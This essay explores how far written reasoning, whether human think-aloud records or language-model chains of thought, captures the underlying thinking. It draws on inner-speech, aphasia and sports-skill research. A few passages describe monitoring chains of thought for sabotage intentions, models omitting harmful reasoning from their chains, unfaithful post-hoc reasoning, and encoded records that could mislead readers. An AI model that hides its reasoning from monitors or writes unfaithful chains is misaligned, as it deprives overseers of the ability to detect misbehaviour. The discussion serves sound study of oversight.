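# Wordless skill and recorded reasoning: what written chains of thought capture of human and machine intelligence

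## What would it mean to reconstruct reasoning from a record of thoughts?

A reasoning trace is a recorded sequence of thoughts. For more than sixty years, psychologists have asked people to talk while they solve a problem, then used the records to infer how they reached a solution. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce traces too. Before they answer a hard question, they write a long passage that reads like someone working it through. AI developers read these passages for signs that a system is about to misbehave. Both uses assume that the text contains a good part of the thinking.

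Human skill gives a reason to doubt that reasoning can be reconstructed from a record of thoughts. A tennis player can return a serve, and a cyclist can take a corner, with little or no thinking in words. In flow, the absorbed and seemingly effortless state that athletes and musicians describe, deliberate control seems to recede. The neuroscientist John Kounios, quoted in National Geographic, draws on a study of improvising jazz players to say that flow comes when the brain lets go and expertise takes over. In an online dialogue, lsusr and SilverFlame compare flow to *mushin*, or "no-mind", and to the similar state in the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi's *Book of Five Rings*. The argument is that if intelligence can work like this, it does not need words, so a written record may leave out much of what produced the performance. The strongest version claims that nobody could rebuild an intelligent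 agent from its written thoughts because they never contained its intelligence.

AI researchers have applied the idea. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) cites brain scans showing that language regions stay largely inactive while people reason. It concludes that models should also be free to reason without words and translate into language only when necessary. *TACIT* (2026), which presents a system that learns to solve mazes from images alone, warns that written reasoning may miss the "felt sense" of spatial relationships that guides people.

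The inference could fail at two points. First, people do some things without words, but this does not show that they do everything that way, and a transcript of long division may lose far less than a transcript of a tennis serve. Second, a language model produces text so differently from the way a person produces speech that a gap in one need not appear in the other.

### Two kinds of record

For humans, the record is a think-aloud protocol. An experimenter sets a problem, tells the participant to say whatever comes to mind, transcribes the recording and tries to infer the reasoning steps from the transcript. Participants talk while they think, and they don't stop thinking when they fall silent. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) has 1,346 such transcripts from 236 people, who worked on 30 problems that needed no special expertise. The median transcript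 is 326 words long. The paper also has traces from 15 language models on the same problems.

The machine record is the chain of thought, the text that a model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. It grows one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word:

1. The model takes in all the text so far. At the start that is only the question.
2. It runs this text once through a fixed stack of layers of arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work at billions of computations for every word.
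3. The result is a set of probabilities for the next token. The software picks one token and adds it to the end of the text.
4. The model takes in the lengthened text and the cycle begins again, until the answer is complete.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write the cycle as S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>), where S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". They compare it to working at a whiteboard while your memory resets every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board, think, and add a single word. You would write down whatever you needed for the next round, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave much of your thinking unwritten.

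In practice the software stores some internal values between rounds to save time, but Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute all of them from the text. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains that a researcher can therefore stop a model, change a line of its reasoning and restart it, and that the model cannot distinguish the altered text from its own. Researchers cannot do this to a person who is partway through a sum.

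So the text carries intermediate results from one round to the next for the model, which talk need not do for a person. It doesn't follow that the text describes what happened within each round. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the computation behind the written words is linguistic at all. According to Amii, people's words mostly match their thoughts when they think aloud, whereas tests of faithfulness (how far a chain of thought reflects what determined the answer) show that a model's often do not. The claim about people is an assumption, and it needs testing as much as the claim about models does.

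### Three things a reader might want from the record

"Reconstructing" someone's reasoning can mean recovering each step that occurred. It can also mean predicting what the reasoner would do if the circumstances changed, such as with different numbers, less time, or a mistake inserted into the working. Or it can mean rebuilding the ability in another person or machine. Training a model on written thoughts doesn't always have that last aim. MIRI (2021), an AI research institute, offered prizes in its Visible Thoughts Project for stories annotated with their authors' thoughts, hoping to make language models easier to understand.

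A record can serve one of these aims and fail another. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program could work out each number from the earlier ones and write down only the result. One rule for finding the next number is to multiply the list, entry by entry, by the same list in reverse and add up the products. After 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, this gives 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. Another rule multiplies only the last entry by a factor that depends on its place in the sequence. Here the factor is 3, and 3 × 14 is also 42.

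Programs that follow these two rules leave identical records, so a reader can't tell from the record which process produced it. The reader can still predict what comes next as long as nothing changes. But if someone alters the 2 to a 3 before the last step, the reversal rule gives 47, while the other rule still gives 42. Rebuilding is easiest, because a student who finds either rule can continue the sequence forever, whether or not that rule produced the record.

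The words in a record might also not mean what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Its record would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program could use this record, but it would mislead anyone else. The example shows that this can happen, not how often it does. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, think that current models mostly use words in their ordinary senses because they are trained on human text.

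Korbak and colleagues want to use chains of thought to spot a model's intention to misbehave before it acts, which is close to prediction. They argue that the text does not have to represent the whole reasoning process for this purpose. If a model writes that it will sabotage a task, the warning is useful even if the text omits much of the reasoning. A chain that looks harmless is weaker evidence of the model's intentions, because the model may have left harmful reasoning out of it.

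Recovering the reasoning does not guarantee that we can rebuild it either. A correct physical account of how a cyclist balances might let an engineer build a robot that rides, but memorizing that account would not teach a person to ride.

### A putt and a puzzle

An imaginary golfer faces a three-metre putt. Thinking aloud, she says that the green is fast and slopes to the left, so she will aim a little to the right of the hole. Then she goes quiet and putts. The transcript records her choice of line but not how she controlled the force and timing of the stroke. A beginner who read it would know where to aim but would probably miss. A caddie could use it to predict where she would aim if the slope ran the other way, but not whether the ball would go in.

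Now take the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) gives this solution:

- 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10
- 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6
- 4 × 6 = 24

Anyone who can do arithmetic can check and repeat these lines, but they contain little about the search. Six pairs of numbers and four operations allow at least 24 opening moves, and the solution does not show why the player chose 13 − 9. She may have tried pairs until something worked, or noticed that 4 × 6 makes 24 and looked for a 6. These two methods would lead her to play the next puzzle differently, which is one reason why Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had people think aloud as they played. The lines might even have been produced after the answer was chosen. *Tracing the thoughts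 of a large language model* describes a mathematical example in which Claude settles on the final number first and then produces steps that arrive at it.

Even so, the record of the puzzle is far better than the record of the putt. Much of the work in the puzzle produces separate results that the player has to keep and reuse, and writing can record these exactly. The putting stroke is a continuous adjustment, so the golfer has no intermediate results to write down.

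For language models, the dependence on the task can be stated mathematically. Nearly all of the leading ones are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers, so one pass can perform only a limited number of sequential steps, however long the question is. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only if the model writes it out as a token. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that on some tasks the model therefore needs the content of its chain. One of their test cases amounts to applying a long list of rearrangements to five objects and asking for the final order, with 60 possible answers. Small transformers that wrote down the running result solved lists of every length tested. When the researchers erased that text before the answer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the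 chain lowered the accuracy of larger, publicly available models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

Shorter tasks may leave no written trace. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could follow three linked look-ups through tables in its prompt without writing out the steps, provided that the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. An empty record is therefore poor evidence that the model took no intermediate steps. The proof by He and colleagues also does not settle what a reader can learn from a full record, because a model can need a chain of thought that a person cannot understand.

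### Unspoken, unconscious, automatic, impossible to state

The putt is a persuasive example partly because the stroke seems to have all four of these properties. A skill can have some of them without the others, but they are easy to confuse. The fact that nobody spoke, for example, doesn't show that nobody could have.

As a boy, the physicist Richard Feynman told a friend that thinking was nothing but talking to yourself. The friend asked how he had described the crazy shape of a car's crankshaft when he was talking to himself. (The blog post *Head-voice vs. quiet-mind* reprints the story.) Picturing a crankshaft involves no words, but it is conscious and takes some effort, and the person can describe the shape afterwards, if clumsily.

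A teacher marks an essay slowly and deliberately, arguing with herself in words over each point, but neat handwriting raises the mark without her noticing. This influence is unconscious, yet anyone who compared enough marks could state it in a sentence.

Reciting the alphabet is **automatic** for an adult, in that it takes almost no attention, yet it consists of words, and the speaker hears every letter and could write the sequence down. A climber absorbed in a hard route may have no words in her head and still be paying close attention. Waterman (2022) traces the question of how automatic flow is to a distinction between "deep flow", or full investment in a demanding activity, and "microflow", which occurs in undemanding everyday routines.

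Some things are impossible to state, even for someone who is concentrating on them and thinking in words. A beginner tuning a violin string listens hard and tells herself "still flat", but she cannot explain what "flat" sounds like to someone who has never heard a note.

These differences affect whether and how a gap in the record can be filled. Someone who left a thought unspoken can add it to the transcript if asked, with some loss in translation. Asking won't reveal the effect of the handwriting, but an experimenter can expose it by having the same essay copied neatly and untidily. Someone who follows an automatic routine may be able to state the general procedure but have little to report about a particular performance. Gaps left by what can't be stated are harder to fill, and how well a description fills them depends on the reader. An acoustician can write that a string is sounding at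 436 hertz instead of 440, which is enough for someone building a tuning machine but doesn't help someone who wants to hear the difference.

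## How much human thinking is done in words?

Many people, like the young Feynman, would equate thinking with talking to yourself. In Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt says that almost everybody believes they have inner speech all the time. He counts an experience as inner speech only if the person silently forms actual words, one after another, as if saying them aloud, so a vague sense of a thought that could be put into words doesn't qualify.

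Reports of inner experience can help measure how often people notice words in their thinking, but even accurate reports can't establish whether that thinking depends on language. Someone might hear words that contribute nothing to solving a problem, or rely heavily on the brain's language areas without noticing any words. Finding out whether thought depends on language requires other evidence, such as what people can still do after a stroke has destroyed most of their language.

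### Sampling experience at random

Hurlburt distrusts what people say about their thinking in general. Researchers who use his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, ask only about single moments:

1. The participant goes about an ordinary day wearing an earpiece, which beeps at random times.
2. At each beep, the participant immediately notes down whatever was in their experience just before it.
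3. Within 24 hours, an interviewer goes through the notes with them, asking what their inner experience was, if any, at each beep. The interviewer tries not to suggest an answer.
4. They repeat this over several days, because most people need practice in separating what they experienced from what they assume they must have experienced.
5. The researchers count the moments that contained, for example, inner speech, and divide by the total number of moments.

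Descriptive Experience Sampling takes five to ten hours of interviews per participant (Van Raalte, Vincent and Dickens, 2019, *Dialogical Consciousness and Descriptive Experience Sampling*), so the studies are small.

Five kinds of experience come up often. Imagine that the beep catches someone opening a kitchen cupboard:

- **Inner speech:** she silently says "we're out of rice".
- **Inner seeing:** she pictures the empty jar.
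- **Unsymbolized thinking:** she wonders whether there is any rice left, and it is definitely rice that she is wondering about, but she experiences no words, images or other symbols.
- **Feeling:** she is annoyed.
- **Sensory awareness:** she notices how cold the cupboard handle is, for no practical reason.

In *The phenomena of inner experience*, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) collected ten random moments from each of 30 students. They found each of the five kinds of inner experience in roughly a quarter of the moments, and more than one kind can occur at once. Unsymbolized thinking occurred in 22% of the moments. A later paper from the same laboratory reports a figure of 28% for inner speech.

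People give very different figures when they estimate from memory. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues, 2019) asked 260 undergraduates to mark on a line, from "never" to "always" or from "none" to "all", how much each of the five kinds featured in their experience. The average mark for inner speech was 68% of the way along. That is far from the beeper figure, though these were different students and a mark on a line is only loosely a percentage.

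People seem to overestimate every kind of experience the questionnaire covers, not just inner speech. The students' average estimates of how much of their experience each kind made up add up to about 280%. The total can exceed 100% because the kinds can overlap, but 280% would mean that nearly three of them were present at any given moment, on average. The beeper studies found much less overlap.

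The averages also hide large differences between people. Hurlburt says that the proportion of inner speech ranges "from zero to 100 percent, and everywhere in between". With only ten beeps per student, however, some of the spread is luck. Suppose that all 30 students had spoken inwardly exactly 28% of the time. Each would have had a 0.72<sup>10</sup> chance, or just under 4%, of showing no inner speech, so about one of the 30 would have seemed to have no inner voice. But a student with the same 28% rate would show inner speech in eight or more of ten beeps only about once in a thousand tries, so luck is a much worse explanation for high scores. A small sample can therefore identify people who talk to themselves a lot much more reliably than people who never do.

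### Whether to believe the reports

In the early 1900s, trained observers in Oswald Külpe's laboratory at Würzburg reported thoughts without any imagery. Edward Titchener's trained observers at Cornell found faint images and sensations in theirs. Neither side could prove the other wrong, and the stalemate helped turn psychologists against introspection. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, returned to much the same phenomenon with a new method.

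Defenders of the beeper method argue that the old laboratories asked people to observe themselves performing artificial tasks, with a theory at stake. With the beeper, a random beep catches people in ordinary life, they take notes within a few seconds, and the interviewer is supposed to have no preferred answer. Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, hold that many people who start out sure that they constantly talk to themselves discover over successive beeps that they rarely or never do. This shouldn't happen if participants were only repeating their prior beliefs.

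Participants could be picking up the interviewer's beliefs instead. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who co-wrote a book-length debate with Hurlburt, doubts that people can reliably describe even their current experience, and several rounds of interviews give participants time to learn which answers are acceptable. Reports of unsymbolized thinking are especially open to this doubt. Someone who had a few words in mind but forgot them before making a note would remember the thought without the words, and Hurlburt and Akhter describe thoughts that never had words in the same way.

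Van Raalte and colleagues cite two kinds of support for the method. First, observers agree well on how to classify the samples, which is reassuring about the interviewers, but they could all agree about a mistaken report. The second, more relevant support is a brain-scanning case study of one trained participant by Kühn, Fernyhough and colleagues (2014). When the beep caught inner speech, the scans showed activity in classic speech areas, and this activity differed between inner speaking and hearing one's own voice. These results make it hard to dismiss her reports of inner speech as invention, but they give less support to her reports that words were absent.

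Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, who study inner speech with questionnaires among other methods, welcomed Hurlburt's detailed descriptions but also described limitations of his sampling method. They and Hurlburt disagree partly about what to count as thinking in words. Their questionnaire measures "condensation", the degree to which inner speech is abbreviated. A condensed fragment may fall short of the full run of words that Hurlburt requires, so two researchers could accept the same report and still disagree about whether the person was thinking in words.

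The 28% figure is therefore best taken as an estimate of how often students notice themselves forming words. The true rate would have to be at least three times as high for people to be talking to themselves nearly all the time.

### Ten golfers in a tournament

Most of these samples come from everyday life, and someone looking for rice isn't exercising much skill. Dickens, Van Raalte and Hurlburt (2018), in *On Investigating Self-talk*, took the beeper to a golf course. The study grew out of the first author's doctoral research, *Inner experience during golf performance* (2007), which gives the players' handicaps. Five were highly skilled, with handicaps between 2 and 7, and five were moderately skilled, with handicaps between 13 and 26. (A handicap is roughly the number of strokes above par that a player needs on a good day, so lower is better.)

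The golfers first learned the method in daily life, which also provided a baseline. They then played an experimental tournament wearing the earpiece, made notes after each beep and gave interviews within 24 hours.

Self-talk, whether silent or aloud, was frequent during the tournament but far from constant. The golfers talked to themselves more while playing than in their daily lives, which counts against the idea that skilled activity silences the inner voice. Silent self-talk was six times as common as talking aloud, so a microphone would have missed most of it. Sports psychologists distinguish remarks that occur to a player ("that's short") from phrases the player deliberately uses to steer their performance, such as a cue to keep the head still. The deliberate, effortful kind, which the researchers call System 2 self-talk, was rare.

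The players reported all five common kinds of experience, along with some that golf brings out. Dickens lists golf-related content, mental preparation, perceptual awareness and inner speech as the most prominent features. Perceptual awareness differs from sensory awareness in having a purpose, as when a golfer studies the slope to choose a line. The players differed a great deal. Some had no self-talk in any of their samples, and one reported no inner experience in more than half of his.

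A random beep will rarely come during a golfer's swing. A round takes about four hours, and if a player hits the ball 90 times and each swing lasts a second and a half, the swings add up to little more than two minutes, or about 1% of the round. Nearly all the beeps will come while the player is walking, waiting, choosing a club or brooding about the last hole. The tournament therefore provides decent evidence about what occupies people during a round of golf, but almost none about what happens in their heads during a stroke. Collecting even a few swings would take hundreds of beeps per player, and players would dislike being beeped in mid-swing. Having golfers think aloud produces a continuous record but interferes with their thoughts.

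Comparing the two groups of five is no more reliable. Dickens suggests that golf-related content and mental preparation may be associated with better performance, but with ten players and such large differences between individuals, a larger study would need to test this. The association also wouldn't show which caused which.

### People who report little inner speech

If thinking required words, people with very little inner speech should find it difficult. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported low levels of inner speech with 47 who reported high levels. They proposed the term *anendophasia* for a lack of inner speech.

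The low group did worse on two tasks. In one, which tested verbal working memory (the ability to hold words in mind for a short time), participants recalled lists of words in order. In the other, they saw pictures of two objects, such as a sock and a clock, and decided whether the objects' names rhymed. Repeating the words silently would help with both tasks.

The groups showed no difference on two other tests, which involved switching quickly between tasks and telling very similar figures apart (University of Copenhagen, 2024). Earlier studies had suggested that inner speech helps with both. Nedergaard thinks people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies. Some participants said they tapped with the index finger for one type of task and the middle finger for the other.

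That is plausible, and a tapped finger can mark which task comes next as well as a silent word can. But it makes the theory hard to test, because a deficit would support it and the lack of one could be explained by a workaround. The Psychologist quotes the researchers as saying that alternative strategies may often mask the differences. To check, someone would have to block the alternative, for instance by keeping participants' fingers busy, and see whether the low inner-speech group then fell behind.

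Andreas Lind's commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025), accepts the differences on the memory and rhyming tasks but not the new diagnosis. Nedergaard and Lupyan compared people who said they had a little inner speech with people who said they had a lot. Lind concludes that neither these results nor earlier ones compellingly show that anyone lacks inner speech entirely. The overestimates in the Nevada questionnaire support his caution, since Nedergaard and Lupyan also grouped people by their general descriptions of themselves.

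Both sides had appealed to Descriptive Experience Sampling, and Hurlburt objected to both in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. Validity, in his sense, matters for a construct such as intelligence, which researchers infer from test scores and other behaviour. Anendophasia, the lack of an inner voice, is an absence in someone's experience, so fidelity matters instead, meaning how closely a description matches the experience itself. On this view, a rhyming test can't establish whether someone lacks an inner voice, however well or poorly they score.

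The dispute over inner speech may not matter much to the question of whether thinking needs words. People with very little inner speech did as well as everyone else on two of the four tasks, and did worse on the two that were about words. They may still process language without experiencing it, a possibility that no questionnaire or beeper can rule out.

### Reasoning when language is gone or busy

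Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage such as a stroke, provides a more drastic test. In severe cases, a person can neither produce nor understand a sentence. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with extensive damage to the left hemisphere. They couldn't reliably work out who did what to whom in a sentence when the grammar was the only clue. Yet they could add, subtract, multiply, divide and solve expressions with brackets. Brackets require something much like grammar, because the solver has to treat the bracketed part as a unit and keep track of the order of the numbers.

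*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) combines evidence from people with severe aphasia with brain imaging. Some people with severe aphasia can solve logic problems, work out causes, and reason about what another person believes. To find the language network in a healthy person, researchers compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. This picks out areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond strongly to language in any form. When the same person does sums or logic puzzles, these areas respond weakly or not at all, and other parts of the brain do most of the processing. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* cites these imaging results to support its claim that models need not reason in words.

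The evidence from scans and the evidence from strokes compensate for each other's weaknesses. A scanner might miss a small contribution from an area that looks quiet, but if that contribution were essential, destroying the area would ruin the ability. The brain might reorganise after a stroke, but that can't explain why the same areas are quiet in people who have never had one.

Baldo, Dronkers and colleagues (2005) found contrary evidence when they gave stroke patients a card-sorting test in which they had to discover a hidden rule, then notice when it changed. Patients with worse language tended to do worse. But a stroke can damage more than one brain system, so the same damage may have harmed both language and reasoning. A few people who lost one ability and kept the other are therefore better evidence than a correlation across many patients. These cases show that the reasoning can happen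 without language, but not that it usually does, or that a healthy person gets no help from words.

The three men had also learned arithmetic long before their strokes, presumably through spoken lessons. Their cases are evidence about what an adult needs to calculate, but they don't show whether a child could learn arithmetic without language.

In articulatory suppression, a person repeats a syllable or short word over and over, which keeps the speech system busy and makes it hard to talk to oneself. Robbins, Anderson and colleagues (1996), in *Working memory in chess*, had chess players of widely varying strength do this while they memorised positions from master games and, in a second experiment, while they chose moves in tactical positions. The suppression made no measurable difference to their memory or their choice of moves. Players did worse when they had to press keys in a set pattern,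 which occupies spatial memory. They chose moves even less well when they had to generate random letters, which demands constant attention. These results were the same for weak and strong players.

This is good evidence that finding a chess tactic doesn't depend on inner speech. The player's working memory seems to hold the board as a spatial layout rather than a verbal description. But repeating a syllable mainly blocks the rehearsal of speech sounds, and may not affect more abstract uses of language, such as knowing that a position is a "pin" or a "fork". The experiment also used short tactical problems, which a player might solve without the kind of verbal plan ("trade queens, then push the passed pawn") that helps over a whole game.

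### What mathematicians told Hadamard

In the 1940s, the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked his colleagues how they thought when working on hard problems. *When is it better to think without words?*, Karlsson's essay on Hadamard's book about the survey, reports that almost all of them said they didn't think in words or equations. They described blurry shapes, nonsense words and vibrations in their hands. When Hadamard worked on infinite series, he pictured a ribbon that was thicker where the important terms might be, and something like a formula that was too blurred to read. He wrote that algebraic signs were fine for easy calculations but "too heavy a baggage" for difficult ones.

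Albert Einstein replied by letter that words, written or spoken, did not seem to play any role in his thinking. He said he thought in signs and more or less clear images, some visual and some muscular, which he could reproduce and combine at will. He had to search laboriously for words later. The thinking he describes is wordless but not unsymbolized in Hurlburt's sense, because it contains images and signs.

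Hadamard's book also records exceptions. George Birkhoff worked in his head with algebraic symbols, and George Pólya thought the decisive idea often came with a well-turned word or phrase.

These accounts are famous, and people who argue that intelligence is wordless rely on them heavily. In them, several people who were extremely good at mathematics describe long stretches of effortful, conscious work in which they noticed few or no words. Hadamard distinguished this work from daydreaming and from the unconscious incubation that produces an answer after someone has stopped working on a problem. Unless these people were all badly mistaken, serious deliberate thought does not always feel like speech.

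Stronger claims need other evidence. The mathematicians were summarising years of work from memory, and the Nevada students made large errors when summarising much more ordinary lives. Hadamard didn't question a comparison group of mediocre mathematicians, who may also see blurry ribbons. A person can report which images accompanied a discovery without being able to tell whether the images produced it. Einstein's muscular sensations might have been part of his reasoning or a by-product of concentration, and he had no way to test which.

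Karlsson mentions a friend who was disappointed to read at 13 that Einstein thought without words, because his own mind didn't work that way. After ten years and thousands of hours of mathematics and physics, the friend reread the passage and recognised himself in it. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that wordless fluency in such a subject may depend on first working through a great deal of it in words and symbols.

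### Where language helps

In *Thought and Language* (1934), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that thinking in general develops through speech. He thought that children first talk to other people, then talk aloud to themselves to manage what they are doing, and finally talk to themselves silently. To test whether talking aloud to themselves served a purpose, he disrupted children's activities, for example by removing the coloured pencil a child needed for a drawing. Children in these situations talked to themselves nearly twice as much, and often made plans aloud, such as using a different colour instead.

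Vygotsky thought that speech also gets shorter as it moves inward. Two people at a bus stop who see the bus need only say "coming", because both know what is coming. Someone talking to themselves always knows the subject, so they can leave out even more. If Vygotsky was right, much verbal thought may be so abbreviated that it hardly feels like speech, and Hurlburt's 28% would be too low. A transcript of such thought may also be useless to a reader, who would not know what the thinker left out.

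Blocking speech does harm some kinds of thinking. Baldo and colleagues also gave the card-sorting test to healthy people, who did worse while repeating a syllable. The clearest example is thinking about exact numbers. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) worked with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no words for exact numbers. Participants could match a set of objects one for one while they could see it, but they made errors when the experimenter hid the set and they had to remember how many objects it contained. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) later found a similar pattern in English speakers doing a verbal task that interfered with their use of number words.

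Fedorenko and Gibson co-wrote both number studies, so they plainly don't think language is useless for thought. The results also don't conflict with *Agrammatic but numerate*. The three men in that study worked with written digits, which represent an exact quantity just as number words do. Both sets of results fit the idea that exact calculation needs a symbol, though not necessarily a word, to keep the quantity fixed while the person does something else. A chess position is different because the board stays in view or in spatial memory.

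Karlsson quotes William Hamilton (the Scottish philosopher, although Karlsson takes him for a mathematician), who compared thinking to digging a tunnel through sand. The digging doesn't depend on masonry, but the tunnel won't get far unless the digger secures each stretch with an arch before starting the next. Hadamard's colleagues worked in roughly this way. They wrote down what they had settled, used it as a base for the next step, and tested their intuitions by trying to prove them. They also had a reason to put off writing, because putting an idea into a sentence means filling in details that nobody has worked out yet, and a guess can look like a result once it is written down.

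As an adult, though, Feynman said he had to work on paper. When the historian Charles Weiner suggested in an interview that his notes were a record of work he had done in his head, Feynman disagreed: "it's not a record, not really, it's working." Hadamard paced the room and stopped, reluctantly, only when he needed to write down a proof. Feynman's papers would therefore contain a good part of his thinking, while Hadamard's would contain mostly the results.

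## Does thinking in words help or harm a skilled performer?

Unlike the chess players who repeated a syllable over and over, golfers, pianists and footballers have to carry out a movement as well as choose one, and many of them believe that thinking gets in the way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that "thinking disrupts smooth coping", by which he meant responding fluently to a situation without deliberating. Bergamin (2016) recounts in *Being-in-the-flow* that Dreyfus applied this to Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who kept botching simple throws when he had plenty of time but could still make very difficult ones in a hurry. Dreyfus inferred from the errors that Knoblauch was thinking during the simple throws, but a player with time to spare might also fail because he is worried.

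### What practice does to a skill

Dreyfus's claim belongs to the automaticity account of skill, in which practice gradually removes the need to think. A learner driver changes gear in separate steps (clutch down, lever across, clutch up) and has to hold each one in mind. Repetition joins the steps into a single unit in long-term memory, and eventually the driver recognises the situation and changes gear with little attention. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner described this progression in three stages in 1967. In the model that Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1986, learners start by following rules and end by responding directly to the situation. The brothers counted a suburban cyclist as an expert in the same sense as a Tour de France rider, who in their view copes in the same way with a harder task.

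The philosopher Barbara Montero accepts that thinking can spoil everyday skills such as riding a bike or hammering a nail. She objects to extending the idea to ballet dancers and professional athletes, most of whom have trained intensively for about ten years. People usually stop trying to improve their driving once it is good enough, but dancers and athletes keep trying to improve, and Montero argues that this takes explicit thought. She cites Tiger Woods, who deliberately changed his swing when he was the top-ranked golfer in the world. He then had what Montero admits was a "rather dismal string of games", which seems to support Dreyfus. She replies that Woods was not yet achieving the swing he wanted.

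The psychologist Anders Ericsson reached a similar position from studies of chess, medicine, music and sport. In his cognitive control account, everyday tasks such as tying shoelaces become automatic because nobody needs to do them any better. Experts keep their skills from becoming fully automatic so that they can monitor what they do and change it. Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed in 1995 that training also gives experts a "long-term working memory", the ability to store task information in long-term memory and retrieve it almost at once. This leaves them room to plan and evaluate while they perform.

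Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) added that different parts of a skill need different amounts of control. A driver can leave braking largely to habit, because the car responds to the pedal in almost the same way every time, but has to keep thinking about the traffic.

Both camps agree that experts become better at planning, but they disagree about whether experts can still consciously control the details of a movement and about how much experts think while performing. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson drew a prediction from each side of the second disagreement. The automaticity account predicts that skilled golfers have fewer thoughts during a putt than weaker golfers, and no more on a hard putt than on an easy one. The cognitive control account predicts that skilled golfers have more thoughts than weaker golfers, and that the number rises with difficulty.

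### Attending to the stroke

In a 2001 study, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers to describe in writing the last putt they had taken. The novices listed about two more mechanical steps than the experts, such as how they held the putter or swung it. Beilock and Carr took the experts' poorer recall as evidence that skilled putting is automatic, meaning that it runs without step-by-step attention.

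Beilock, Carr and colleagues, in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), then tested whether attending to the stroke does any harm. They had 21 experienced golfers putt on an indoor carpet from nine marked spots. The golfers were between 1.2 and 1.5 metres from a square of tape, and the ball was supposed to stop on it. After 20 practice putts, each golfer took 20 putts in each of two conditions:

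- **Attending to the stroke:** the golfer monitored the swing and said "stop" at the exact moment the club head came to rest.
- **Listening to tones:** the golfer heard a series of tones and said "tone" whenever a particular one came up.

During practice, the ball stopped an average of 15.1 cm from the target. With the tones, the average was 13.7 cm, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. When the golfers focused on the stroke, the average rose to 19.4 cm.

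The golfers putted worse because of where they had to direct their attention. They had to say a word aloud in both conditions, but only one condition made them worse, so speaking wasn't the cause. Neither was having something else to listen for. The harmful instruction directed their attention to an odd moment, when the club head comes to rest. The ball has gone by then, so they were monitoring something that could no longer help the putt.

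A second experiment used football. Ten novices and ten experienced players, all right-footed, dribbled a ball around six cones. In one condition they heard a tone every few seconds and had to say whether they had last touched the ball with the inside or the outside of the foot. In the other, they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" whenever they heard it. Beilock and colleagues recorded these average times, in seconds:

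| | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

When the experienced players paid attention to what they were doing, they were about a second and a half slower with their right feet, which left them little faster than the novices, but nearly a second faster with their left. This made them faster with their worse foot than with their better one. Each player made only two runs per foot in each condition, so the exact times are rough, but differences in talent or motivation can't easily explain a reversal between the two feet of the same people.

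Later golf experiments produced similar results. Beilock, Bertenthal and colleagues found in *Haste does not always make waste* that novices putted better when they attended to the stroke than when tones distracted them. In *From attentional control to attentional spillover*, Beilock and Gray (2012) asked golfers to judge whether a sound came nearer the start or the end of part of the swing. The experts' shots were at their least accurate during this task.

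The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Richard Masters, who wrote in 1992 about explicit and implicit knowledge of a movement. He proposed that attention breaks a practised movement back into the separate pieces the performer first learned. The performer then has to start each piece separately, which is slower and allows errors between one piece and the next.

### Listening to golfers putt

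Arsal and colleagues think the descriptions that golfers wrote for Beilock and Carr reveal little about what the golfers were thinking. The instructions, which began "Pretend that your friend just walked into the room," asked for a lesson detailed enough to let the friend make the same putt. One expert listed seven steps, including placing the putter behind the ball, looking at the target, taking the putter back and swinging through. Someone watching could have written nearly all of this list. The golfers had also taken at least 70 putts before writing anything, and they may have filled gaps in their memory with what instructors had taught them.

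This objection weakens the recall study but doesn't apply to the 2002 experiments, which measured where the ball stopped. Arsal and colleagues argue that those experiments could not show that ordinary thinking does harm, because the experimenters had chosen what the golfers should attend to and nobody had recorded what golfers think about when left alone.

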